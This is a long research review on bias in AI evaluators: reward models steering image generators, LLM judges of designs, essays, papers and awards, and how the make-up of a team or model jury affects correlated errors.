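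Image generators can also produce explicit images without added reward-guided optimisation. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added none when they generated 5,984 images of people with two generators. They had people rate 1,200 of the images. About 22% of the rated images had explicit content, even though the developer of one generator had trained it on images meant to be safe for work. Prompts with supposedly ugly traits, such as a wide nose, produced explicit images more often than other prompts. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared each image with its starting point, so the increases they measured are in addition to the generator's existing tendencies.

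#### Changes in race and gender

In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender, such as a doctor working in a hospital. They first searched for noise that would make the generator produce, for example, a Black female doctor. They then optimised the image and checked whether the person still appeared to be in the same group. They classified each person by comparing the image with average CLIP embeddings of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

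With HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the images that started with a Black subject ended up classified as White. Among all images that started with a non-White subject, the share that ended up classified as White was 89.2% with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. The vast majority of images that started with a White subject were still classified as White.

Part of this shift could come from the generator. Generators rarely produce some groups from a neutral prompt, so the researchers had to search for starting noise that produced them, and almost any change might push the image back towards the usual result. Two findings suggest that the reward models also contribute. When the researchers reversed the optimisation to lower the score, more of the non-White subjects kept their original classification. They also report no comparable shift towards White subjects with PickScore,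 which they tested with the same generators and method.

The direction of the gender changes differed between experiments. With ImageReward, more than 39% of images that started with a female subject ended up classified as male. Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 with prompts that asked only for a face, and found that 61 of 300 images changed from male to female and three from female to male. Most of the faces that changed age looked younger. Both the reward models and the prompts differed, and the occupations in the ImageReward prompts may have made those images more likely to change to male.

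Abdel Magid and colleagues compared scores for sets of generated images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender, to see whether the scores could explain the changes. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even when the caption was negative, such as "dishonest". These two models therefore seem to rate a White person as the best match for almost any description. VQAScore, which measures how well an image fits its caption, ranked White subjects highest for positive captions and much lower for negative ones.

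The models tended to score images of each gender higher in jobs where that gender is more common. But they also scored images of men higher in many jobs that employ mostly women, and did not score images of women higher in jobs that employ mostly men. The gaps were smaller when the images included uniforms and workplaces. Images in the same set sometimes differed in earrings, facial hair or background, so these details may explain some of the gap between groups.

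Image generators tend to produce attractive faces, which is consistent with reward models favouring them. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared faces from 27 generators with photographs and found that the generated faces were generally more attractive, according to both people and software. About 23% of the generated faces scored above the median professional fashion model. This doesn't show how much reward models contribute, because training data and prompts also affect attractiveness. Of the 18 open models on LMArena's image leaderboard in August 2026, Mannering and colleagues found that ten had received some form of preference training and three had not. The documentation didn't make clear whether the other five had.

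### Skin tone in generated and real faces

Sets of generated images have a weakness as a test of bias. When a generator draws a person with darker skin, it may also change the lighting, the pose or the amount of detail, and a scorer could be responding to any of these. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, August 2026) tries to avoid this problem by changing only the lightness of the skin within a single image.

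Xu made seven versions of each face, from 15 points darker to 15 points lighter on a standard lightness scale, without changing the rest of the picture. The test used four scorers on 54 generated faces and 210 photographs of real people. One measure, asymmetry, compares the scores of the lightened and darkened versions, and is negative if the darkened ones score higher. The other, the effect on best-of-n selection, compares the skin tone of the highest-scoring of four candidates with that of one picked at random. It is given in degrees on a scale that dermatologists use, and is negative if the highest-scoring candidate is darker.

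| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Best-of-four shift, generated faces | Best-of-four shift, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's predictor | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −0.051 (not significant) | −0.008 (not significant) | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | +0.014 (not significant) | +0.016 (not significant) | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

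The scorers use different scales, so the asymmetries are comparable only within a row. On generated faces, LAION's predictor seemed to strongly favor darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four faces made the result darker by about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. On real faces, the asymmetry was less than a sixth as large and favored lighter skin, and choosing by score no longer shifted skin type.

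For each of the four scorers, Xu compared the two measures in the table and a third for whether any change lowered the score. Only four of the 12 results showed a significant reversal, with significant effects of opposite sign in the two kinds of image. One was the asymmetry for LAION's predictor, and the other three all came from HPSv2, whose scores barely changed in either test. PickScore's selections moved slightly towards darker skin in both.

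The main pattern on real faces was different. LAION's predictor and PickScore scored the original photograph close to the highest and gave lower scores when Xu made the skin lighter or darker. Changing the lightness of the background instead lowered the scores by a similar amount. These two scorers therefore seem to penalise signs of alteration, which Xu calls a fidelity preference. The term fits LAION's predictor better, since it also penalised blur and changes of hue, while PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs.

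Xu attributes the misleading result on generated faces to differences in how the generator draws light and dark skin. That explanation seems incomplete, because the test compared each face with altered copies of itself, which should cancel out differences between pictures. The generated faces may have been too bright, so that darkening improved them. They also came from only three scenes, so the result may not apply to other generated faces.

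#### Which earlier findings does this affect?

Xu's results most directly weaken claims, based only on generated faces, that a scorer prefers light or dark skin. They also give some support to Taylor and colleagues' view that LAION's predictor responds to realism, but do not affect the rest of their audit. Xu did not test captions or art, and Taylor and colleagues scored existing images, so a generator's quirks would not explain the low scores for Islamic or Egyptian art.

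The rankings by race that Abdel Magid and colleagues found are more open to doubt, because they also came from generated images. Xu's results are a reason to repeat that test with photographs, but they don't contradict the rankings. Making skin lighter or darker leaves hair and facial features unchanged, and a scorer could respond to those. Abdel Magid and colleagues decided against classifying people by skin tone, partly for this reason and partly because lighting in generated images distorts it. Xu also checked whether the penalty for altering a photograph differed between racial groups. After correction for multiple tests, only HPSv2 showed a difference, but with 30 photographs per group the test could easily have missed a modest one.

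The findings on optimisation still stand because they come from generated images, which are all that a reward model scores when it steers a generator. The rise in sexualised images and the shift towards White subjects occurred in the kind of picture that users would receive. Similarly, a developer who used LAION's predictor to pick the best of four generated faces might get the shift towards darker skin that Xu dismisses as an artefact. The results on real faces are the relevant ones for a developer who filters photographs.

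HPSv3's scores rose with attractiveness in unedited photographs, but no effect of body shape has been confirmed in this way. When Xu stretched or narrowed the torso in generated images to test for one, scores fell as the distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) and had almost no relation to how wide the body looked (0.004). The lower scores for "chubby" faces also came from edited images, so it remains uncertain whether these scorers penalise heavier people in ordinary photographs.

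## How do models judge designs, competition entries and written work?

Model judges can match experts' ratings of some qualities of a design about as closely as trained novices do. This agreement is limited evidence of good judgement, because a model that copies experts also copies any taste they share. Tests have found that models' verdicts on originality are unstable, but have not found a consistent penalty for unfamiliar work. Some models give lower scores to writing in certain dialects or by people with certain first languages, and higher scores to papers from famous universities.

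### Learning from winners and experts

A developer can train a model on past results to predict which entries won or what scores experts gave. A user can also put a few rated examples in a prompt and ask an existing model to rate new entries the same way. In both cases the standard comes from past results or ratings.

Developers usually check such a judge by comparing its ratings with experts' ratings of new entries. This shows whether the judge has learned the experts' standard, but not whether that standard is right. Suppose each expert's score is the sum of an entry's merit, a taste that all the experts share, and that expert's own noise. The parts are independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Two experts' scores then have a correlation of 0.75. A judge that measured merit perfectly would have a correlation of 0.71 with each expert, while one that reproduced both merit and the shared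 taste would reach 0.87. The biased judge therefore does better on this check. It even agrees with each expert more than the experts agree with each other, because its ratings have none of their noise.

### Engineering sketches

In *AI Judges in Design*, an MIT-led team including Edwards and Tehranchi tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 934 early engineering sketches of milk frothers. Two experts and three novices had rated each sketch from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The novices had trained on examples chosen by experts.

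Most of the AI judges saw descriptions of nine sketches with their expert ratings, then rated the rest. The researchers compared each judge with each expert on nine statistical tests, which covered agreement, size of errors, ranking and overlap among the top-rated sketches. On most tests, a judge passed if its result was no more than 20% worse than the result from comparing the experts with each other. The table shows the average number of tests passed by OpenAI's o3, now an old model, and the range for the novices.

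| Quality | o3, against expert 1 | Novices, against expert 1 | o3, against expert 2 | Novices, against expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 7.7 | 5 to 9 | 7.0 | 3 to 9 |
| Creativity | 4.0 | 3 to 4 | 7.0 | 4 to 5 |
| Drawing quality | 4.3 | 2 to 5 | 8.7 | 8 |
| Usefulness | 3.7 | 1 to 3.3 | 1.7 | 1 to 2 |

In one run on creativity, o3's ratings differed from expert 2's by an average of 1.08 points, while the two experts differed by 1.26. But the experts' creativity rankings had a correlation of only 0.21, so a judge needed only 0.17 to pass the ranking test. Both o3 and the novices did badly on usefulness, where the experts agreed most. Experts may judge usefulness with technical knowledge that nine examples can't convey.

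One of the tests is especially easy to pass, because it counts a judge as equivalent to an expert if their average scores are within one point of each other. One novice passed it against expert 1 on creativity, even though their rankings had a correlation of −0.02. A judge that gave every sketch the expert's average score would also pass.

The team also used 143 sketches of smartphone holders, which three experts had rated. On technical goodness, meaning how well a design suited the manufacturing process, the third expert passed all nine tests against each of the other two. The o3 judge passed an average of 5.0 tests against one of those two experts and 7.3 against the other.

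The researchers chose only examples on which two experts agreed, which gives the model a clear standard but hides the cases where experts disagree. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, a 2025 paper on creativity ratings, warns that majority votes can erase systematic and meaningful disagreement. Edwards and colleagues estimate that rating 1,000 designs this way would cost about four-fifths less than paying an expert to rate them all. It would also apply the taste behind nine ratings to the other 991 designs, and the researchers warn that AI judges could amplify experts' biases.

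Models that reason before answering did best on sketches, but this advantage may not extend to other kinds of design. *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026) found that reasoning models did no better than others, and that GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at about 73%.

### When high accuracy means little

A judge can also agree with experts for reasons unrelated to taste. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in its own pilot test, where three experts had picked the better item in each of 250 pairs. The preferred item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a judge that always picked the first item would have matched the experts that often. A rule based on a word in the filenames matched them in 91.2% of pairs.

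Shuffling the order removed the first problem, but the pairs of books, brands and technical work were too easy to show how a model would choose between two strong finalists. All five models then scored 100% on these pairs, and the experts had also agreed almost completely. The models' scores differed only on the visual pairs, where they ranged from about 84% to 91%.

A model judge's preference for the first entry it reads can also decide a close contest, but organisers can have it compare each pair in both orders and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes. A preference for long entries, or for text written by the same model, is harder to remove. An entry's length and authorship are the same in either order, so these preferences can keep the same people off a shortlist however many times the judge repeats the comparison.

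### Creative awards with an AI juror

The Epica Awards, an advertising prize judged by journalists, tried an AI juror alongside its 2023 competition. According to the trade publication MM+M, the organisers gave GPT-4 Turbo written descriptions of shortlisted campaigns and averaged its scores over 80 runs. The scores had no effect on the awards. They correlated only weakly with the human jury's scores, at about 0.25, but a low correlation was likely because every campaign had already impressed people enough to reach the shortlist.

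The AI gave an average of 7.45 out of 10, compared with the jury's 6.60. Higher average scores don't necessarily change who wins. But the organisers also noticed that the AI mistook ideas from earlier campaigns for new ones, while the journalists recognised them, and this could change the winner.

For their tenth anniversary, the Belgian MIXX Awards announced an AI jury president called Pearl, which was to choose the winner of a special award. Trend Hunter's *Artificially Intelligent Awards Juries* says, without giving test results, that Pearl can spot originality but is "still learning to recognize if an original idea is also meaningful".

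### Do these judges penalise unfamiliar work?

Award-winning designs offer a partial test, since juries often reward distinctive ideas. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 403 winning works into briefs that left the appearance open, and had six image generators produce a design for each brief. A single model then scored the generated designs and the winners separately, without labels showing which were which. On average, it gave each generator's designs lower marks for originality than the winners. Only one generator, ArtArk, beat the winners on overall score, and the benchmark's code is hosted under ArtArk's name.

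This judge evidently didn't penalize the winners for their ideas. But its instructions said that realism and polish should not automatically raise a score, so a judge without that guidance might behave differently. The 100 posters in the test came from an award for work from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so the result is limited evidence about other traditions.

Models that judge research ideas have been much less consistent. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They paired ideas that reviewers had praised as original with ideas that reviewers had called unoriginal or that an older model had generated. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 percentage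 points.

The same prompt change could help one model and hurt another. When models judged ideas one at a time, removing a warning against trivial contributions from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 score by 10.0 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to novel and unoriginal ideas. An entrant's chances could therefore depend on which model the organisers picked and how they worded the prompt.

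Other tests point to different weaknesses:

- **Avoiding extremes.** In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models rarely called an idea "not novel" and also tended to avoid the extremes of the scale. Such a judge may give a highly original entry the same mark as a moderately original one, which leaves something else to decide between them.
- **Sensitivity to wording.** In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), models' creativity scores had a correlation of only 0.159 with human reviewers' scores. Asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" changed which answers a model preferred.

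None of these tests kept quality fixed and varied only how familiar the work was, so a steady penalty is still possible.

Evidence on AI screening of start-ups seems to be scarce. At a Harvard competition with more than $500,000 in prizes, an algorithm chose which human judges would assess each start-up. Judges rated its matches an average of 3.90 out of 5, against 3.94 for matches made by people, a difference that chance could explain (Xi, Pi and colleagues, *Who Is a Better Matchmaker?*, 2026). The algorithm took hours to make the matches instead of a week. The ratings measure how well judges' expertise fitted the start-ups, but not whether the assignments affected who won.

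### Essays and first languages

Essay scoring has larger datasets and clearer comparisons between groups. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a model trained on 480 essays with human scores. The test set had 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, and the model chose the same band for 77.8% of the essays.

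Within each band, the model gave speakers of European languages higher scores than speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.33 points for medium-band essays, 0.30 for high-band essays and 0.21 for low-band ones. Among essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model placed 85.6% of those by German speakers in the same band, but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. If a college accepted only essays that the model placed in the high band, the impact ratio for these Japanese speakers relative to the German speakers would be 0.60.

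Some of the gap probably reflects real differences in quality. Human raters placed 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' high-band essays were probably nearer the top of the band. If each region's scores follow a normal distribution, such differences would explain roughly 0.2 points of the gap in the high band, 0.1 in the medium band and almost nothing in the low band. Mistakes by the human raters could explain some of the rest, because within a band, an essay from a higher-scoring group is more likely to be one they underrated.

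The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't seem to be the cause. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of these essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

A model can also infer a writer's first-language background from the essay alone. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to score essays by US school students and, separately, to guess each writer's first-language background. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. This doesn't show that recognising the writer caused the errors, since the essays that are easiest to identify may contain the most unusual English and so be harder to score.

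### Dialect penalties

Testing a model with names can miss a bias against dialect. Most recent chat models show little or no penalty for Black names in hiring. But in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated text in African American English as less professional in tone than text in standard American English, and its writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, although the gap was statistically significant in only 14. Models may also penalise informal writing. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave it lower marks in maths, programming and essays, even when the prompt told them not to.

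The evidence on reward models is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used software to translate pairs of chatbot answers into African American English and tested 17 reward models on both versions. The models picked the preferred answer an average of 4 percentage points less often in the translated version. In one case, a model scored a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN above an answer that gave the PIN when both were in mainstream English, but reversed the ranking when they were in African American English.

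All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions higher than the automatic translations into African American English. On pairs written by people, only six models significantly favoured mainstream English, while nine significantly favoured African American English. The automatic translations may have sounded unnatural, so some of the penalty could be for awkward text. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect check, because they came without the questions that reward models normally receive.

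### An author's institution

A model's review can contain useful information about a paper. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that finance papers a model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three journal within two years, after accounting for the authors' reputations. Human editors decide what those journals publish, so the model's scores could predict publication partly because they reflect the editors' tastes.

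Adding an author's name or university can change the score a model gives an otherwise identical paper. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), GPT rated economics papers about 0.39 points higher under the name of a top male economist than with no name. All the models tested rated papers with an MIT or Harvard affiliation higher than anonymous copies.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 252 machine-learning papers, each with affiliations from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Most comparisons were ties, but all nine models favoured the highly ranked universities more often than the lower-ranked ones. With one model, QwQ-32B, 21.4% of the papers that the conference had rejected passed the bar for acceptance under a highly ranked university, compared with 17.5% under a lower-ranked one. Among the papers that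 the conference had accepted, 3.2% fell below the bar under a highly ranked university and 7.9% under a lower-ranked one.

Tied scores can hide a preference. Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same whole-number score in 94% of comparisons. When all the scores it could have given were averaged, weighted by their probability, the highly ranked university came out ahead in 68.6% of comparisons and behind in 26.6%. Many of these differences may be tiny, but they would decide the order of tied papers if a conference ranked them more finely.

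The effect was smaller in a study of ten papers published in *PNAS*. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini assess the papers with invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious universities. A less prestigious affiliation lowered quality scores by 1.0% when the model acted as an editor and by 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, though the evidence for this increase was weak. The effect could be larger for borderline papers, since these ten had already passed peer review.

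Removing the author's name and university prevents this bias only if the model can't recognise the paper. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers, probably because earlier versions or news coverage were in its training data. It stopped recognising the papers only after the researchers changed the titles and abstracts.

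## Does it matter who is on the team that checks the evaluator?

The make-up of a team matters mainly because people who make the same mistakes can't correct one another. Arguments for diverse teams often treat three claims as one: that members of affected groups are less biased as individuals, that people from different groups make different errors that partly cancel out, and that they notice different faults. The best experiments found no sign that members of affected groups are less biased, but some sign that errors differ between groups. The evidence on noticing faults is thinner and comes mostly from audits and interviews without a comparison group.

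### Are members of affected groups less biased?

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this on people who build evaluators. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the biographical details on a job application. Most were attending a university machine-learning bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. Each program scored 20,000 people who weren't in its training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. Everyone scored had taken the same standardised test, so the researchers avoided the problem of selective labels. They also ran matched-pair tests that changed only a person's recorded gender.

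The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Skewed sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Skewed sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Skewed sample | The reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting for a skewed sample |

An earlier abstract with the same title, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), calls the skewed sample a "dataset of convenience", containing people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.

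The skewed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' own effort, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and the resulting programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

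Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. This result is more reliable for gender than for race. Women made up 29% of the engineers, but only about 5% were Black or Latino, which is around 20 people across four groups. The task also gave the engineers little chance to use knowledge of the people affected, since the researchers had already chosen the data and the outcome to predict.

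VentureBeat's headline for this result, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, suggests that some individuals were more biased than others, but the article reports that they were about equally biased. The difference was in how closely their errors matched.

Human selection committees provide similar evidence. *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) examined about 100,000 applications for professorships in Italy and Spain, where evaluators were assigned to committees at random. Having more women on a committee did not increase the number or quality of the women who qualified. Individual votes suggested that female evaluators were not significantly more favourable to female candidates than male evaluators were. Men also became less favourable to female candidates once a woman joined the committee.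 The random assignment makes this strong evidence that adding women to a committee doesn't automatically help female candidates, though the study covers only academic careers in two countries.

### When do different errors cancel out?

In the experiment with engineers, programs written by two men were more likely to have correlated prediction errors than programs written by a man and a woman. A woman's program was about as accurate as a man's but made different errors, so averaging the two gave better predictions than averaging two men's programs.

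If the errors of two programs each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, the error of the programs' average has a variance of (1 + r)/2. That is 0.8 when r is 0.6 and 0.5 when r is 0. These values of r are illustrative, because the workshop paper does not report how large the correlations were.

Better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less bias against a group. If two engineers train programs on the same skewed data and both programs underrate women by five points, the average of their ratings does too. Since the data caused most of the bias in this experiment, a mixed team working from one skewed dataset would probably still have most of that bias.

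The same reasoning explains the earlier formula for how much bias a panel removes. Suppose each of k judges has a personal lean for or against some group. The leans vary from judge to judge with variance σ², and any two judges' leans have a correlation of ρ, the bias correlation. When the panel averages its scores, it also averages the leans. The variance of that average has k terms of σ² from the judges themselves and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ² from the pairs:

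$$\text{Var}(\bar{\delta}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term in the brackets but leaves ρ as a floor. The average lean of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n, so the panel is worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] of them, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. For a few values of ρ, panels of different sizes are worth this many independent judges:

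| Bias correlation | Three judges | Twelve judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | None |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Two judges with unrelated leans remove more bias than twelve whose leans have a correlation of 0.6. A judge who differs from the others can be worth adding even if that judge is more biased. Suppose a single judge could be paired with another whose leans are the same size and have a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's. A partner with unrelated leans would remove more bias as long as those leans were less than about 1.5 times as large.

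Correlated leans also make an applicant's chances depend more on where they apply. Arbuzov simulated employers with three interviewers each. The interviewers leaned for or against a group that made up 35% of applicants, but the leans balanced out across all employers. With independent leans, the group's share of hires typically differed from one employer to another by about 11 percentage points. When all three interviewers at an employer had the same lean, the difference rose to about 18 points. Letting each interviewer veto a candidate, instead of averaging their scores, made almost no difference to the spread.

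Giving one person the final decision has mixed effects. In another of Arbuzov's simulations, two panels of eight narrowed the field, and either a new panel or one executive made the last cut. When panel members' leans were independent, the group's share of hires varied by 8.4 points between firms with a new panel and 13.9 with an executive. When the leans had a correlation of 0.8, the spread was 17.5 points with a new panel and 15.0 with an executive. But the executive's judgements were noisier, and the share of hires who succeeded fell from 85.9% to 83.9%.

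All these results depend on assumed values, since, as Arbuzov acknowledges, nobody has estimated the model's bias parameters from a real panel. The closest measurement Arbuzov cites is a study by Scullen and colleagues (2000) of managers who were each rated by seven people. Raters' personal leanings accounted for 62% of the variation in one sample and 53% in another, while leanings shared by people in the same role, such as peers or subordinates, were small. That suggests human panels can average away a lot of individual bias. But the study grouped raters by role, not by gender or race, and a leaning that all seven raters shared would have looked like a real difference between managers.

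### Juries of language models

Researchers can measure shared errors more easily in language-model judges, because they can give many models the same questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 questions had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same formula, the nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

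The majority verdict of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but with independent errors the expected number was less than one. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

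A jury can still be useful if nobody knows in advance which model is best. The nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so their majority vote was 4.5 points more accurate than a model picked at random.

Choosing models from different developers made little difference. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most similar pairs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each combined models from different developers. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46. These models are now old, but newer ones may not be more independent, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

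Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on these questions. The comparison favours people because the human majority defined the right answers, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

Much larger juries don't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three kinds of question and found them worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. The figure depends on what a jury is for, and when the researchers measured how closely the models' split of votes matched the split among people, the jury was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people.

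Choosing the members carefully helped more than adding members. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by between 25% and 56%, and its accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. The models they added ranked between 15th and 32nd for individual accuracy, while those they removed were among the top six. An employer that builds a panel from its highest-rated judges may therefore get the same opinion several times.

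There is also evidence in favour of small juries. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measured bias in ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Bias fell steadily as juries grew from one model to five, with the largest drop from adding the second. The formula predicts this pattern, since with a correlation of 0.39, juries of one to five models are worth 1.0, 1.4, 1.7, 1.8 and 2.0 independent judges.

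Bias fell further when the members also differed in other ways, such as their prompts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the models had the same prompt. Using the same prompt may therefore be one reason the models' errors are correlated.

Agreement within a jury can also be misleading. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had language models predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of something. Pairs of judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real outcomes. Acting only when both judges' panels were unanimous improved accuracy a little, but gave a verdict in only 21% of cases.

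Judges can share errors even when they are different kinds of software. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models from two other vendors. Disagreement among the human raters, or their unwritten conventions, might explain some of the correlation.

A model that checks another model can miss errors they share. Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models' answers. When the judge and the graded model made the same mistake, the judge marked it as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge.

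Judges can also favour answers from their own model family for reasons other than shared mistakes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare pairs of answers. After controlling for answer quality, they found that each family favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The choice of panel changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a panel balanced between families. Many of these verdicts were unstable anyway, because swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55.4% of them.

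A second model is most useful as a checker if it resists the bias that affects the first. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that no model in its test resisted every kind of bias well, and that the best checker depended on the kind of bias. GPT-4o, for instance, was the worst of the tested models at resisting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view, so it made a poor checker for that bias.

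Most of these studies tested models on texts or factual questions, so the exact correlations may not apply to hiring, but the underlying problem does. All ten post-trained models that Bone and colleagues tested were less likely to choose older candidates, so a jury of those ten would have penalised older candidates too.

### How a team can entrench its own majority

A team's make-up can change who joins it later. Arbuzov models a team of 12 people of two types, A and B, who are equally good at the job. Each time a random member leaves, the team scores 60 applicants and hires the one with the highest average score. Every member adds a bonus h, measured in standard deviations of applicants' true quality, to the scores of applicants of their own type.

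Suppose the team has seven As and five Bs. An A applicant gets the bonus from seven of the 12 members and a B applicant gets it from five, so the averaged scores favour As by

$$\frac{7}{12}h - \frac{5}{12}h = \frac{h}{6}$$

The majority also loses members more often, because a randomly chosen leaver is an A 58.3% of the time, so it tends to grow only if As win more than 58.3% of the openings. That happens when h is above about 0.90, a value that gives As an advantage of only 0.15 standard deviations. This small advantage is enough because the best few of 60 applicants have very similar scores.

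| Own-type bonus (h) | Chance that a 7–5 majority wins the next hire | Teams split at least 9–3 after 40 replacements | Typical number of replacements for a 9–3 team to reach 6–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 12 |
| 0.6 | 56% | 38% | 22 |
| 0.9 | 58% | 58% | 40 |
| 1.0 | 59% | 65% | 56 |
| 1.5 | 64% | 89% | 1,331 |

The figures in the third column apply if each original member's type was decided by chance. Even without any preference, 15% of teams end up lopsided. Lopsided teams become steadily more common as h rises, so training that reduces the preference helps at every level.

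Attracting more applicants can help a majority entrench itself, even if the additional applicants are evenly mixed. The majority starts to grow at a bonus of 1.36 with ten applicants per opening, but at only 0.69 with 500.

The simplest remedy in the model is to give both types equal seats on the hiring panel. An A and a B applicant then each get the bonus from half the members, so the bonuses cancel whatever the size of h. Each type fills half the openings, while the majority still loses members more often, so the team moves back towards balance. But a balanced panel can't remove a bias that both types share, such as when As and Bs both underrate Bs.

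The remedy also assumes that people judge the same way regardless of who else is on the panel. The members in Arbuzov's model don't talk, bargain or react to each other. But men on the Italian and Spanish committees seemed to become less favourable to female candidates when a woman was present. If members recorded their scores before meeting, the discussion couldn't affect those scores, but knowing who else was on the panel still could.

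### Who notices which faults?

Someone may notice a fault because they know something their colleagues don't, even if they are no less biased overall. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen and Sundar, 2025), an experiment in which people saw examples of the faces used to train a system that recognises emotions. In one version, the happy faces were mostly White and the sad faces mostly Black. Most participants did not notice the skew, but Black participants were more likely to notice it, particularly when the sad faces were Black. People were also more likely to see a problem once the system performed worse for one group, which suggests that looking through a dataset is a poor substitute for testing the system's results.

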